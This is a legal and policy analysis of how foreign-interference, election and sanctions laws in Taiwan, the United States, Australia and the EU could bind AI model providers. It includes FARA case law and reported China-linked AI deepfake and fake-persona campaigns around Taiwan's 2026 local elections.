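# What Foreign Interference and Election Laws Require of AI Model Providers in Taiwan, the United States, Australia and the European Union

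## The laws, the actors and a running example

Two kinds of law apply to foreign interference in a country's politics. One requires people who work for a foreign government or party to declare that work, or forbids it. The other regulates elections, including who may pay for campaign advertising, what an advertisement must disclose and which lies about a candidate are crimes. Legislators wrote most of these laws before software could produce a convincing comment or fake a politician's voice. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) dates from 1938, when Congress was worried about Nazi propagandists. Its purpose, according to the US Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, is to let the government and the public know the source of material that foreign agents distribute to influence American opinion.

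Generative AI has added a kind of company that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote the older laws. An AI model provider develops a model that produces text, images, sound or video, or offers such a model to others through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. The provider does not campaign or publish, but its product can do much of the work of a propaganda office, and its logs may hold the first sign that somebody is using it that way. Whether the law imposes duties on the provider, or only on the person who types the requests and the site that carries the results, depends on the country and even more on the kind of duty.

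Taiwan, the United States, Australia and the European Union have taken different legal approaches. China claims Taiwan's territory and has not ruled out force, and Taiwan's main statute on foreign interference is about hostile powers. The United States has relied on disclosure and sanctions. Australia has used criminal law, and a 2018 act created its first foreign interference offences (Ross 2025, *The Weight of a Word*). The EU regulates AI models directly, which the other three mostly do not.

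### The running example

An invented case will serve to test each law. A foreign state wants a candidate in another country to lose an election and pays a contractor to help. The contractor buys access to a chatbot and a video model through a reseller, a business that buys access to AI models in bulk and sells it on. One company, the provider, developed both models. The contractor uses the chatbot to write 10,000 comments and the video model to make a fake clip of the candidate confessing to a crime. Three weeks before the vote, the contractor posts the comments and the clip on social media from accounts that look local. The provider's abuse team, which looks for misuse of its models, notices one week before the vote.

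Because of the reseller, the provider has no contract with the contractor and may not know the contractor's name. The law also treats the comments and the clip differently. A comment may contain only an opinion and use nobody's likeness, so a rule about faked video does not cover it, even if the same person posted thousands of others. The case leaves open which state is paying because much depends on that under Taiwanese law and under sanctions.

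### From developer to voter

In the running example, a developer trains a model. A seller builds the model into an app or offers access to it over an API. The seller may be the developer, another firm or, as here, both. A user asks the model for content. A platform, meaning a service that publishes what its users post, carries the content, and a voter sees it.

The EU's AI Act has the most exact terms for the early links, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines them. A "provider" is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, for money or free. A "deployer" is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The contractor is a deployer because the work is paid. A volunteer who made the same clip at home out of conviction would probably not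 be one.

The Act distinguishes the model, which is the trained network, from the system, which is the working product around it, such as a chatbot. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the law firm CMS, notes that the two can have different providers, with duties at both levels. This makes the reseller's role hard to classify. If it builds the model into a chatbot under its own brand, it becomes a provider itself (the Act's term is "downstream provider"). If it passes on somebody else's finished chatbot, it is usually a "distributor". But the definition of a distributor covers only AI systems, not models, so on that wording a reseller that sells only raw access to a model may have no role under the Act.

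*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps the six kinds of operator the Act recognises: providers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers, distributors and product manufacturers. Social platforms are not among them unless they build or use AI themselves. A separate EU statute, the Digital Services Act, covers platforms.

Taiwan's election law for legislators and local officials also gives different actors different duties. According to the Taipei City Government's text, *公職人員選舉罷免法*, current to July 2026, newspapers, broadcasters and internet services that run campaign advertisements must check who is buying them. Broadcasters and internet platforms must take down a deepfake of a candidate (synthetic sound or video that others could take as real) after the candidate sends them a request backed by a police examination. Anyone who spreads a deepfake to swing an election commits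 a crime, and that could include a voter who passes it on with the same intent. None of these articles mentions the company whose model made the deepfake.

Most of the statutes impose one duty on one link in the chain. FARA, for instance, binds the person who acts for the foreign state. Two kinds of rule apply more widely. Sanctions bind everyone under a government's jurisdiction who might do business with a listed person, whatever their trade. The criminal law on helping others commit offences can in principle apply to any link, provided that the people there knew enough.

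### Influence, interference and disinformation

Governments constantly try to influence each other, mostly in the open, as when an ambassador writes a newspaper article or a trade ministry hires lobbyists. *Countering foreign interference*, from Australia's Department of Home Affairs, calls such activity a normal part of international engagement as long as it is open, transparent and lawful. Foreign interference is covert, deceptive, coercive or corrupt. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Factsheet 2* adds that foreign actors direct, subsidise or carry out the activity, or somebody does so on their behalf. The contractor's activity clearly meets that definition because its accounts were made to look local. Had the contractor argued for a trade deal under the foreign government's own name, that would have been influence, and the main legal question would have been whether registration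 was required.

Plenty of conduct falls between the two. A 2021 paper on Australian policy, *The domestic security grey zone*, is named after this grey area. For example, a commentator might take an embassy's money, believe every word they write, and not disclose the payment. It is unclear whether that is covert. Ross devotes an article to the word "covert" and to whether it leaves the Australian offences proportionate.

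Under Taiwan's Anti-Infiltration Act (Presidential Office, *反滲透法*, 2020), by contrast, the first test is who gives the instructions. An "infiltration source" is the government, a political party or another political body of a hostile external power, an organisation that one of these set up or in substance controls, or a person whom any of them sends. According to the Taipei Times (2020), the hostile powers are those at war or in a military standoff with Taiwan, or those that advocate endangering its sovereignty by non-peaceful means. Nobody may campaign in an election on an infiltration source's instructions, on its commission or with its money. The ban does not depend on concealment, so the contractor could sign every comment with the name of whoever is paying and still break it. Secret work for a friendly government falls outside the Act.

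FARA is broader than either. Its "foreign principal" can be a foreign government or political party, a foreign company, or almost any person abroad, and someone who acts merely at the principal's request can be its agent. But FARA requires disclosure rather than forbidding agents to speak.

Disinformation and interference overlap but are not the same. *Taiwan Counters FIMI* (Yu, 2024), whose title refers to foreign information manipulation and interference, describes the test for disinformation that a task force of Taiwan's cabinet adopted in 2018, which requires malicious intent, falsified content and harmful results. The clip of the confession would meet this test even if a domestic rival had made it. An interference campaign, in turn, can contain no false statements. Many of the 10,000 comments might express opinions that real citizens hold, while deceiving readers about who is speaking.

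This difference matters in practice to an AI model provider, which may see a faked confession in the output but cannot see the foreign money and usually cannot see the accounts from which the contractor posts. So a provider might see what a law about false content covers, but a law about foreign direction concerns something that happened between two other parties.

### What a company has to know

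Liability for a customer's conduct often depends on what a company's staff knew, and when. In Australia, *The Criminal Code* (1995) defines the relevant states of mind, and the other jurisdictions use similar ideas, with variations. Under the definition of knowledge, which the law firm Sydney Criminal Lawyers sets out, a person knows of a circumstance if they realise that it is already the case or will normally come about. Recklessness about a circumstance means being aware of a substantial risk that it exists and taking that risk when, given what the person knows, doing so is unjustifiable. Under strict liability the prosecution need not prove any state of mind, though in Australia an honest and reasonable mistake about the facts is still a defence. If there is evidence of such a mistake, the prosecution must disprove it, according to the Attorney-General's Department's guide to the Code.

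For the first two weeks of the running example, nobody at the provider knows about the campaign, though the staff know that some customers misuse the company's models. A prosecutor might argue that this general awareness amounts to recklessness, but it falls well short of awareness of a substantial risk in this particular account.

Suppose the abuse team then finds thousands of comments written in the voices of local people, along with a faked confession. It now has good reason to think that somebody is deceiving voters, but it does not yet know that a foreign state is paying, which may be the fact that matters under a foreign interference law. The reseller, which sits between the provider and the customer, might know more. In the last week, whether the provider closes the account, asks the reseller for a name, warns the platforms or waits would then matter a great deal in any argument about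 recklessness. Under the Australian Code, proof of knowledge is also proof of recklessness, so the same evidence can serve for both.

Strict liability makes the date of discovery much less important. The leading example is US sanctions, which *U.S. Sanctions Enforcement*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes as primarily a strict liability regime. A company's unfamiliarity with the rules may lead to a milder official response, but it is no defence. If the contractor turned out to be on a sanctions list, the provider could have been in breach from the first request, two weeks before anyone noticed anything.

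### The main statutes

Seven terms cover nearly all the duties in these laws. *Register* means to declare work for a foreign principal. *Refrain* means not to do or help with something forbidden. *Refuse service* means to turn away people on a list. *Verify* means to check who is buying an advertisement. *Label* covers notices people can read and marks only software can detect. *Remove* means to take content down, and *assess risk* means to study and reduce the harm that a service or model might do to society. Two entries also contain a host protection, which shields a service from liability for what its users post.

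| Jurisdiction | Statute | Year | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Anti-Infiltration Act | 2020 | Refrain |
| Taiwan | Public Officials Election and Recall Act | 1980; deepfake rules 2023 | Refrain, verify, label, remove |
| Taiwan | Presidential and Vice Presidential Election and Recall Act | 1995; deepfake rules 2023 | Refrain, verify, label, remove |
| Taiwan | Social Order Maintenance Act | 1991 | Refrain |
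| United States | Foreign Agents Registration Act | 1938 | Register, label |
| United States | Section 951 of the federal criminal code (agents of foreign governments) | 1948 | Register |
| United States | Federal Election Campaign Act | 1971 | Refrain, label |
| United States | International Emergency Economic Powers Act (the basis for most sanctions) | 1977 | Refuse service |
| United States | Section 230 of the Communications Act | 1996 | None (host protection) |
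| United States | State laws on election deepfakes | From 2019 | Refrain, label |
| United States | California AI Transparency Act | 2024 | Label |
| Australia | Commonwealth Electoral Act | 1918; foreign donation rules 2018 | Refrain, label |
| Australia | Criminal Code | 1995; foreign interference offences 2018 | Refrain |
| Australia | Autonomous Sanctions Act | 2011 | Refuse service |
| Australia | Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme Act | 2018 | Register, label |
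| European Union | Digital Services Act | 2022 | Remove, assess risk (also host protection) |
| European Union | AI Act | 2024; amended 2026 | Label, assess risk |
| European Union | Regulation on political advertising | 2024 | Verify, label |
| European Union | Sanctions regulation on Russia's destabilising activities | 2024 | Refuse service |
| European Union | Directive on lobbying for third countries | Proposed 2023 | Register |

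Unlike the EU, Taiwan has no general law on digital services. Yu reports that the legislature never deliberated on two drafts, from 2018 and 2022, and that the Anti-Infiltration Act was the only wholly new law against foreign manipulation, while the others amended older laws.

The European entries are the least settled. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, which postponed some of the Act's deadlines. The Act's transparency duties still began to apply on 2 August, according to the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The directive on lobbying is not law. Member states agreed their negotiating position only on 2 December 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Transparency of interest representation* (2026), and talks with the European Parliament come next.

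## How foreign operations have used AI models

Before Taiwan elected its mayors and county chiefs on 28 November 2026, journalists, academics, police and intelligence officers investigated suspected Chinese campaigns that used AI. Most of the material they found attacked President Lai Ching-te's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which Beijing calls separatist. China has long denied interfering in Taiwanese elections.

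### Fake videos

BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, and the Taiwanese outlet The Reporter together found more than 500 fake videos about the DPP from a network linked to China (summarised in 洪, 2026, *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣*). Most of the videos carried the watermark "noxparable" or came from accounts of that name. Since May 2025 they had drawn tens of millions of views, more than half of them in the four months before the election.

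The most widely shared video put the face of Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei, on a man taking drugs. Shen denied it and took legal action, and Taiwanese fact-checkers concluded after a forensic examination that the clip was a deepfake, according to Radio Free Asia's *台北市长选举热战 查核组织揭AI深伪影片* (2026). Other videos spread a rumour that Lai held a US green card and would abandon Taiwan in a war. The same network also published plain mockery, such as a video of Lai in a McDonald's uniform. Few viewers would think that video was real, so a law about deceptive deepfakes would probably not cover it.

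Some of the accounts that spread the videos had ties to Borderless, a Chinese company that Taiwan's main intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau, had earlier accused of running information campaigns against the island. Many accounts that claimed to be in Taiwan sometimes used simplified characters, the script of mainland China, and most of these showed a location in the mainland or Hong Kong. They posted mainly during office hours. This is good evidence that paid staff in China ran the accounts. It is weaker evidence of state direction, on which the application of Taiwan's Anti-Infiltration Act depends, because a commercial content business would show the same patterns.

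Taiwanese officials compiled their own list and told Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, that some 260 accounts had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026). Most of the videos targeted DPP politicians and policies, and some accused Shen of bullying other students at school. The officials' list may overlap with the BBC's.

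Shen's campaign office said Meta took down a fake audio clip imitating Shen's voice 73 minutes after the campaign reported it through a government channel (三立新聞網, *AI深偽沈伯洋聲音！數發部與Meta「73分鐘」通報＋下架假訊息*, 2026).

### Fake people

Much of the activity in Taiwan came from accounts posing as ordinary citizens, as did the contractor's 10,000 comments in the running example. Officials flagged nearly 2,700 such accounts on Threads, a text-based platform popular in Taiwan. Almost all were less than four months old. One government report sorted 2,400 of them into 27 clusters of accounts with similar Chinese names and different numbers, a sign that somebody had registered them in batches. Of these accounts, 74 per cent listed China as their location, about 25 per cent listed none and 1 per cent listed Russia. The report concluded that operators "in China or Russia" had created them.

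Meta removed the accounts and said that its systems had already disabled many of them. It also said that none had posted about the election and that most had no followers. Officials described a slow method in which an account chats about fortune-telling, gains credibility, then criticizes the government and says it will not bother to vote. Both descriptions could be right if Meta caught the accounts before they turned political. The accounts could also have been ordinary spam, since openly showing Chinese locations would be odd for a covert operation. As 曾 (2026) pointed out in *中國疑大舉介入台灣選舉！《路透》揭2700可疑帳號、AI影片鎖定沈伯*, Meta did not address the 260 video accounts.

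Researchers at Vanderbilt University in the United States and Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese non-profit, looked for personas that were already active, according to a New York Times report summarised in webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026). Vanderbilt built a tool that compares language patterns, tone and word choice to distinguish human users from automated ones. In October and November it detected traditional, hybrid and AI-powered fake activity. The researchers called some accounts "cyberborgs" because they combined AI-generated images with posts by human operators.

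Some of these accounts spent months posting provocative AI-generated pictures on Instagram, then introduced politics on Threads as the vote approached. Others posted about food, animals and celebrities. A few seemed to support the DPP but interacted with pro-China accounts in ways that amplified Beijing's messages. Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist, remarked on the campaign's patience. A tool that judges by style can produce both false positives and false negatives, and the coverage gives no error rate for it.

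The project had grown out of earlier Vanderbilt research on GoLaxy, a Chinese company that was developing AI tools for disinformation campaigns. That research found that GoLaxy was exploring "hyper-targeted" messaging, or generating large volumes of content to sway people who hold particular views. The OECD's AI incident database entry *China Uses AI-Generated Personas to Interfere in Taiwan Elections* (2025) describes AI systems from Zhongke Tianji, GoLaxy's Chinese name, for creating fake personas aimed at the 2026 and 2028 elections. The database's summaries are machine-written, so the entry's claims need confirmation from other sources. The Vanderbilt team found no evidence of targeted operations of this kind in the 2026 campaign. In August, experts cited in Radio Free Asia's *Taiwan steps up AI defenses as China election interference fears grow* (2026) had predicted targeted interactions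 with voters, deepfakes and fake recordings. Deepfakes and a fake recording did appear.

Researchers found two more groups of accounts on Threads. In June, *Chinese Network Launches Hundreds of Fake Dating Accounts* (Lin, 2026) reported that NewsGuard, a company that tracks false information online, had found 294 coordinated accounts posing as attractive women looking for Taiwanese husbands. NewsGuard thought the accounts would turn political before the vote. In December, after the vote, Doublethink Lab described suspected China-linked accounts that were mostly critical of the DPP, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026). Shen chaired Doublethink Lab before entering politics, so its findings about attacks on the DPP need support from others, and the BBC and Reuters investigations provide some.

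### The official counts

In an October report to legislators, Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted more than 2.5 million items of Chinese online information aimed at Taiwan in the first nine months of 2026, about 48 per cent more than the 1.69 million in the same period of 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026). That already exceeds the 2.314 million that the Taipei Times reports for all of 2025.

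Reuters describes the 2.5 million items as "disputed or false", so the total includes material that is contentious but not untrue. The bureau did not limit the count to election content or AI-generated content, and energy, food security and defence were among the main subjects. Each item counts equally, however many people read it. The bureau alleges that China used AI to make videos and to collect information on candidates' policies and polling, but the total does not show how much of the activity involved AI.

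The police count was much narrower. *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) reports that police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation by 16 November. Judicial authorities were investigating more than half of these further, 145 cases involving 193 Taiwanese suspects. The 251 cases included smears, invented opinion polls, impersonation of candidates or government agencies, wrong voting information and rumours of fraud. Asked whether the disinformation came from China, Kuo Shih-chieh of the National Police Agency said this was hard to determine because perpetrators use virtual private networks to disguise their location. Kuo did say that foreign forces were involved, and that a high proportion of fake posts on subjects other than the election came from overseas addresses.

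Some of the material did not favour Beijing's preferred side. Somebody circulated a fake film poster showing Chiang Wan-an, the incumbent mayor of Taipei from the Beijing-friendly Kuomintang (KMT), as a gunman eliminating Shen and two other candidates. Chiang's office reported it to the police and denied making it. A fake like this can hurt a candidate by appearing to support them, and the image alone does not show whether a foreign operator, a domestic rival or an overenthusiastic supporter was behind it.

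### The tools and what their makers could see

Almost all of this evidence comes from the accounts that published the material, and it seldom identifies the model. Neither the Reuters story nor 洪's summary of the BBC investigation names the video generator. The "noxparable" watermark doesn't identify it either, since it matches the accounts' name and looks like the network's own brand.

The clearest trace of a language model in use is a line from an AI prompt that somebody accidentally left in a published post. *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao 2026) describes the post, which appeared on a Chinese content farm, a site that publishes articles in bulk. The line was an instruction to rewrite the article in Traditional Chinese for a Taiwanese audience, preserve historical accuracy and stay within 500 words. The operator deleted it within two minutes, but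 a research team led by Austin Wang, a political scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, found it in the post's editing history.

The incident is good evidence that the farm was targeting Taiwan, but the prompt alone would have given the model's provider little reason for suspicion. Newspapers, publishers and tourist boards ask for the same kind of rewriting every day, and this prompt asked for accuracy. Only the volume of requests, the account's history or the articles themselves could make a provider suspicious, and the account history might be missing if the farm bought access through a reseller.

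Other operators seem to work in a similar way. An expert quoted by Focus Taiwan, the English-language service of Taiwan's Central News Agency, said that the Boundless Group, based in Qinhuangdao in northern China, has used AI to rewrite Chinese articles in Taiwanese style and spread them through non-political fan pages. Boundless may be the same firm as Borderless, since both names could translate the same Chinese word. A week before the vote, 三立新聞網 reported that Taiwanese security agencies had traced content farms, including one named WeTalk, to Beijing. It said the farms published columns under the names of dozens of real Taiwanese scholars and used AI and fake accounts to add volume.

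Foreign operations have not always needed AI. In March 2026 Meta reported that it had disrupted a network from China that ran several Facebook pages promoting pro-Beijing narratives and criticising Taiwan's ruling party. Its operators connected through Taiwanese proxy servers to look local and spent about $15,000 on advertising, paying in Hong Kong dollars, Chinese yuan and Taiwan dollars. Jao judges that the network relied on manual coordination. Meta also develops AI models, but it detected this network in its role as a platform, using connection and payment records.

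How much a provider can see depends on how the operator runs the model. Customers can reach a closed model only through the provider's app or API, so every request passes through the provider's computers. The provider's staff can read the prompts if its policies allow, close the account and warn others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on this kind of misuse, which can include the operator's own instructions, something outside investigators almost never get. Jao notes that China-linked operations have used language models for strategic planning as well as for writing. Such planning leaves no trace on social media, so the provider may be the only company to see it.

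The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained network for anyone to download and cannot see how it is used after that. Operators can also build their own tools, as GoLaxy was doing, or host someone else's on their own machines, like the Russian centre that the United States sanctioned in 2024. The Taiwanese record contains no breakdown of which options the video makers used, and no case in which an AI company gave the first warning. Taiwan's government and Shen's campaign warned Meta, and journalists and researchers warned the public.

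### Reach and effect

The reported audiences vary greatly. The 2,150 videos on the government's list attracted 2.35 million interactions, such as comments and shares, or about 1,100 per video. Posts from 100 of the accounts that Doublethink Lab studied drew more than 25 million views. The noxparable videos drew tens of millions of views, in a country of about 23 million people. Yet most of the 2,700 flagged accounts had no followers. An average may reflect a few popular videos and many that drew little response, and a view may come from another bot, a fact-checker or someone outside Taiwan.

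None of these figures measures a change in votes. The officials who spoke to Reuters thought the aim was often to make people dislike each other, grow disgusted with democracy and stay home, which is harder to detect than a swing between parties. After Taiwan's presidential and legislative elections of January 2024, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars* described several Chinese attempts to manipulate voters, in a campaign that included AI avatars and faked paternity tests. The institute judged that these attempts probably had minimal impact on the integrity of the results, and gave most of the credit to Taiwan's civil society. This was an expert assessment rather than a measurement, and the technology has improved a great deal since.

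China can also reach Taiwanese audiences by amplifying genuine statements from Taiwanese critics of the DPP, which requires no fabrication. IORG, a Taiwanese research group with some US and European government funding, examined 560,000 videos that 1,076 official Communist Party media accounts posted on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in the last quarter of 2025. About 18,000 discussed Taiwan, according to Malay Mail's *Chinese state media amplify Taiwan opposition voices to undermine DPP government* (2026). Reuters and IORG found that state media were increasingly amplifying these critics, including influencers and politicians linked to the KMT. The critics may have no contact with Beijing.

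### What a duty on Western providers could have touched

The Taiwanese record includes about a dozen campaigns or groups of accounts, some of which probably overlap. Two of them, the state media clips of real critics and the Facebook network that Meta removed, would have gone ahead without generative AI. GoLaxy is a Chinese company building its own tools. The evidence against the 2,700 Threads accounts and the 294 dating profiles concerns how they were registered and coordinated. The use of AI in the accounts that Doublethink Lab described in December is unclear.

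That leaves six cases in which AI clearly or allegedly produced the material: the noxparable videos, the videos on the government's list, the Vanderbilt personas, the farm with the stray prompt, the farms that borrowed scholars' names and the Boundless Group's rewritten articles. If all six used closed Western models, a duty on the providers of those models could have applied to about half the recorded cases. But none of the evidence ties any of the six to a Western model, so the share could also be zero. Chinese companies offer capable models too, many of them open-weight.

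Even within the six, a duty would have worked unevenly. A provider could reasonably refuse to put a named candidate's face on a man taking drugs, because the request shows the problem. The provider would see no such problem in a request for 500 accurate words in Traditional Chinese, or for a picture that a persona posts on Instagram months before mentioning politics. Investigators found these operations largely through registration patterns, account locations, posting hours and the currency of advertising payments, which platforms record and model providers usually do not.

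## Registering and labelling work done for a foreign principal

Registration laws let people campaign for a foreign government as long as they declare whom they work for. If the running example took place in the United States, the contractor would have to register under FARA but, having built fake local accounts, would not. Whether the provider would also have to register is harder to settle, because it earned money from the campaign through the reseller and its models generated the comments and the clip.

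### Who counts as an agent

FARA defines an agent by both a relationship with a foreign principal and an activity in the United States. According to the Justice Department's *FARA Index and Act*, the relationship exists when someone acts "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of the principal, or of a middleman whose activities a foreign principal finances or directs, wholly or in major part. The contractor is probably such a middleman, so somebody who works at its request could become an agent of the state without ever dealing with the state.

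"Request" is the widest of these words. According to Covington's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act ("FARA")* (2026), a guide from a law firm that advises companies on the statute, a request can trigger registration even without a written contract or a fee. A prompt is a request in the everyday sense, so on a literal reading the provider acts at the contractor's request 10,000 times. The Justice Department reads the word more narrowly and says it looks for evidence of "tasking", meaning that the principal gave the agent a job to do. It is hard to say that a company whose software automatically answers millions of strangers has accepted a job from any one of them.

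### Which activities count

The law covers the agent only if it also does one of several listed things in the United States, for the principal or in its interests. The best known is "political activities", which means anything the person believes will influence, or intends to influence, American officials or the public on policy or on a foreign government's political interests. A provider that doesn't know about the campaign has neither that belief nor that intention. It may well have the belief once its abuse team has read the comments, although a smear about a candidate's honesty is not obviously about policy.

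Other activities on the list have no such mental element, and three of them could describe a chatbot if taken literally:

- A "publicity agent" publishes or disseminates information of any kind, directly or indirectly.
- An "information-service employee" furnishes information about the politics, economy or culture of a foreign country. Comments praising the paying state's economy would fit, while comments about an American candidate would not.
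- A "political consultant" informs or advises anyone about American policy, which chatbots do all day.

The Justice Department has often read these terms more narrowly than Congress wrote them. In 1989 it told Congress that Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, did not have to register for advising foreign clients. In its view, political consultants had to register only if they went beyond advice, for example by arranging meetings with officials. This narrower reading is the department's practice, and a later administration could abandon it.

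A provider's location does little to exempt it from these rules. The department has treated activity as taking place within the United States when an online platform was "clearly viewable" there, and when a remote service would originate there. Covington notes that federal courts have not addressed this interpretation.

### RM Broadcasting

The closest court case concerns RM Broadcasting, a Florida company that buys and sells radio airtime. In November 2017 it agreed to put the programmes of Rossiya Segodnya, a Russian state news agency, on another company's AM station in Washington almost around the clock until the end of 2020. In June 2018 the Justice Department (2018) told RM in a letter that it had to register. RM sued for a ruling that it did not, and lost in May 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Court Finds RM Broadcasting Must Register as a Foreign Agent*, the litigation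 was the first civil enforcement action under FARA since 1991.

RM defended itself much as an AI company would. It said that it merely resold airtime, did not know what was in the programmes, had no say in them and did not intend to help Russia. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order Granting the United States Department of Justice's Motion for Judgment* (2019) rejected these arguments. Judge Robin Rosenberg found that RM also had to transmit the programmes unchanged, keep the equipment running, coordinate maintenance with the agency and report any shutdown, and that the agency could withhold payment for bad service. Those terms put RM under the agency's direction or control, and transmitting the programmes made it a publicity agent. Neither status depended on RM's knowledge of the content or its intent. The contract denied that either side was the other's agent,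 but this did not help RM because FARA defines agency more broadly than ordinary law does.

Some of this applies closely to AI providers. Their business contracts for API access often promise a level of uptime, notice of maintenance and credits for outages, and their terms of service often deny any agency relationship. If such promises amount to control, and neither the denial nor ignorance of the content matters, then a provider that signs such a contract with a foreign ministry should carefully consider whether FARA applies. The law is also aimed at covert campaigns. John Demers, then the assistant attorney general for national security, said after the ruling that the department's concern was the identity of the speaker, not the content of the speech.

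RM, however, had promised to get the programmes to the public, whereas a provider returns text or video to its customer, who decides whether anyone else will see it. The definition covers "indirect" dissemination, but it still requires someone to disseminate something. RM's argument that somebody else ran the transmitter failed because indirect dissemination was enough. RM's contract also barred it from altering the programmes, while providers usually keep the right to refuse a request or close an account, so the customer has much less power over what the provider does.

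The judge did not require knowledge of the content. But RM knew who its customer was, so the judge had no reason to consider a company that did not know it was serving a foreign principal. The provider in the running example does not know the contractor's name.

A company that only produces content can fall under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act. RIA Global, which produces content for the Russian outlet Sputnik, was ordered to register in January 2018, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. But RIA Global had Russian government funding, so it is a poor comparison for a business with millions of unrelated customers.

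The ruling is also weak precedent. One district judge decided the case on the written pleadings, RM could not afford to appeal, and other courts are free to disagree. Ordinary sales of model access probably do not make a provider an agent. A provider that adapted a model to a ministry's messages, committed staff to the project and posted the output would be in roughly RM's position, and arguably a worse one, because it would have helped to create the content.

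### The commercial exemption

RM never properly raised what may have been its best argument, which was FARA's exemption for "private and nonpolitical activities" that further the genuine trade or commerce of the foreign principal. Trade includes buying services, and Inside Political Law's *Florida FARA Case Leaves Troubling Precedent* (2019), by two Covington lawyers, argues that Rossiya Segodnya's purchase of airtime clearly qualified. The judge did not rule on the exemption because neither side briefed it. Without it, the lawyers note, a local cinema that contracts to show a foreign film would be a publicity agent. They advise companies that would rather not register, but their cinema example is hard to answer.

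A state can buy propaganda as a commercial service. The US Department of Justice does not allow the commercial exemption for activities that a foreign government directs or that directly promote its political interests. Anyone who claims an exemption has to prove that it applies.

An AI provider's exemption depends largely on whether the "activity" is the sale of access or what the customer does with it. Nearly every provider is exempt if only the sale counts, but a provider could lose its exemption because of the contractor's comments if the customer's use counts. The first reading fits the statute better, because the statute defines political activity by the belief or intention of the person engaging in it. A provider that did not know what the contractor was doing could therefore still be exempt, even though its ignorance would not have stopped it from being an agent under the RM ruling.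 That protection would weaken once the provider's abuse team worked out what the account was for, and a provider that kept selling to the contractor would then struggle to prove that its part was nonpolitical.

Newer evidence comes from advisory opinions, in which the department's FARA Unit tells a company or person whether a planned activity requires registration. In October 2025 the department posted 17 of them without announcement and took them down less than a week later. They include several from late 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach* (2025). The most useful one for a provider, dated 2 December 2024, concerned a foreign ambassador who would invest $200,000 in an American company for a fifth of its equity, which the company would use to develop feature films. The unit found that this would make the company a publicity agent, without discussing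 whether the films were political, but decided that the commercial exemption applied.

That step was missing from the RM case, and it somewhat helps companies that sell creative tools. However, the department used to look at publicity agents only where there was also political activity. If it has dropped that limit, more companies will depend on an exemption they must prove they qualify for.

A separate exemption covers activities "not serving predominantly a foreign interest". Under the current regulations, even political work for a foreign company, including a state-owned one, can qualify if it directly furthers the company's business and a foreign government neither directs it nor gains directly from it politically. In January 2025 the department proposed replacing these criteria with a broader weighing of foreign against domestic interests. One factor, according to Steptoe's *DOJ's Long-Awaited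 Update to the FARA Regulations*, would be whether commercial activities help a foreign business more than a domestic one. Four of the 17 opinions already seemed to weigh interests this way and treat the old criteria as secondary.

The proposal has remained under consideration through a change of administration. The department left it off a long list of regulatory actions it withdrew in September 2025, as Inside Political Law's *DOJ Withdraws Dozens of Regulatory Actions, Keeps FARA NPRM* (2025) noted. In August 2026 the department announced that it was considering a final rule with "many, but not all" of the proposals, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). The department expects the rule to clarify how to label digital media and to expand the exemptions that corporations commonly use, which is nearly the reverse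 of what the 2025 draft proposed for those exemptions. It gave no date for the final rule.

### The label and the penalties

An agent who has to register must also put a conspicuous statement naming itself and the foreign principal on any informational materials it distributes in the United States for that principal. It must file copies of the materials with the department within 48 hours. The labelling requirement applies whether a person or an AI model wrote the materials, and it is separate from the rules on marking AI content.

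A provider that is not an agent does not have to attach this label. Even if it were an agent, the requirement would achieve little, because the contractor would delete the label from the provider's text before posting it.

A wilful violation carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Breaking the labelling rule alone carries up to six months and $5,000. Directors and officers are personally responsible for seeing that their company registers. A provider that did not know it was serving a foreign state would not be acting wilfully, but the department can seek a court order requiring registration without proving wilfulness, as it did against RM.

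An agent has ten days to register, but the provider in the running example notices the campaign only after two weeks. If it was an agent from the start, it has already missed the deadline. Closing the account might protect it from a civil suit to make it register, at least in Washington, D.C. In 2024 the federal appeals court there held that the Justice Department could not force Steve Wynn, a casino developer whom it accused of lobbying for China, to register after the alleged relationship had ended. The ruling does not bind other circuits and leaves criminal charges available. Since February 2025 the department has reserved those charges for conduct resembling traditional espionage, although Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026) reports that it issued a public reminder of the penalties in September 2026.

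The reminder also covered Section 951 of the federal criminal code, which punishes people who act in the United States as agents of a foreign government without first notifying the attorney general. This is a smaller risk for a provider because the section covers only work for foreign governments or officials and requires an agreement to operate under their direction or control, so a request is not enough. It also excludes people engaged in a legal commercial transaction.

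### Australia's scheme

Australia's Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme Act, as passed in 2018, adopted FARA's general idea but with a narrower scope. It defines foreign principals as governments, political organisations, and companies or individuals with certain ties to them, so it does not cover work for an ordinary private company abroad. People must register if, on a foreign principal's behalf, they lobby, pay out money or undertake "communications activity" in Australia to influence politics or government.

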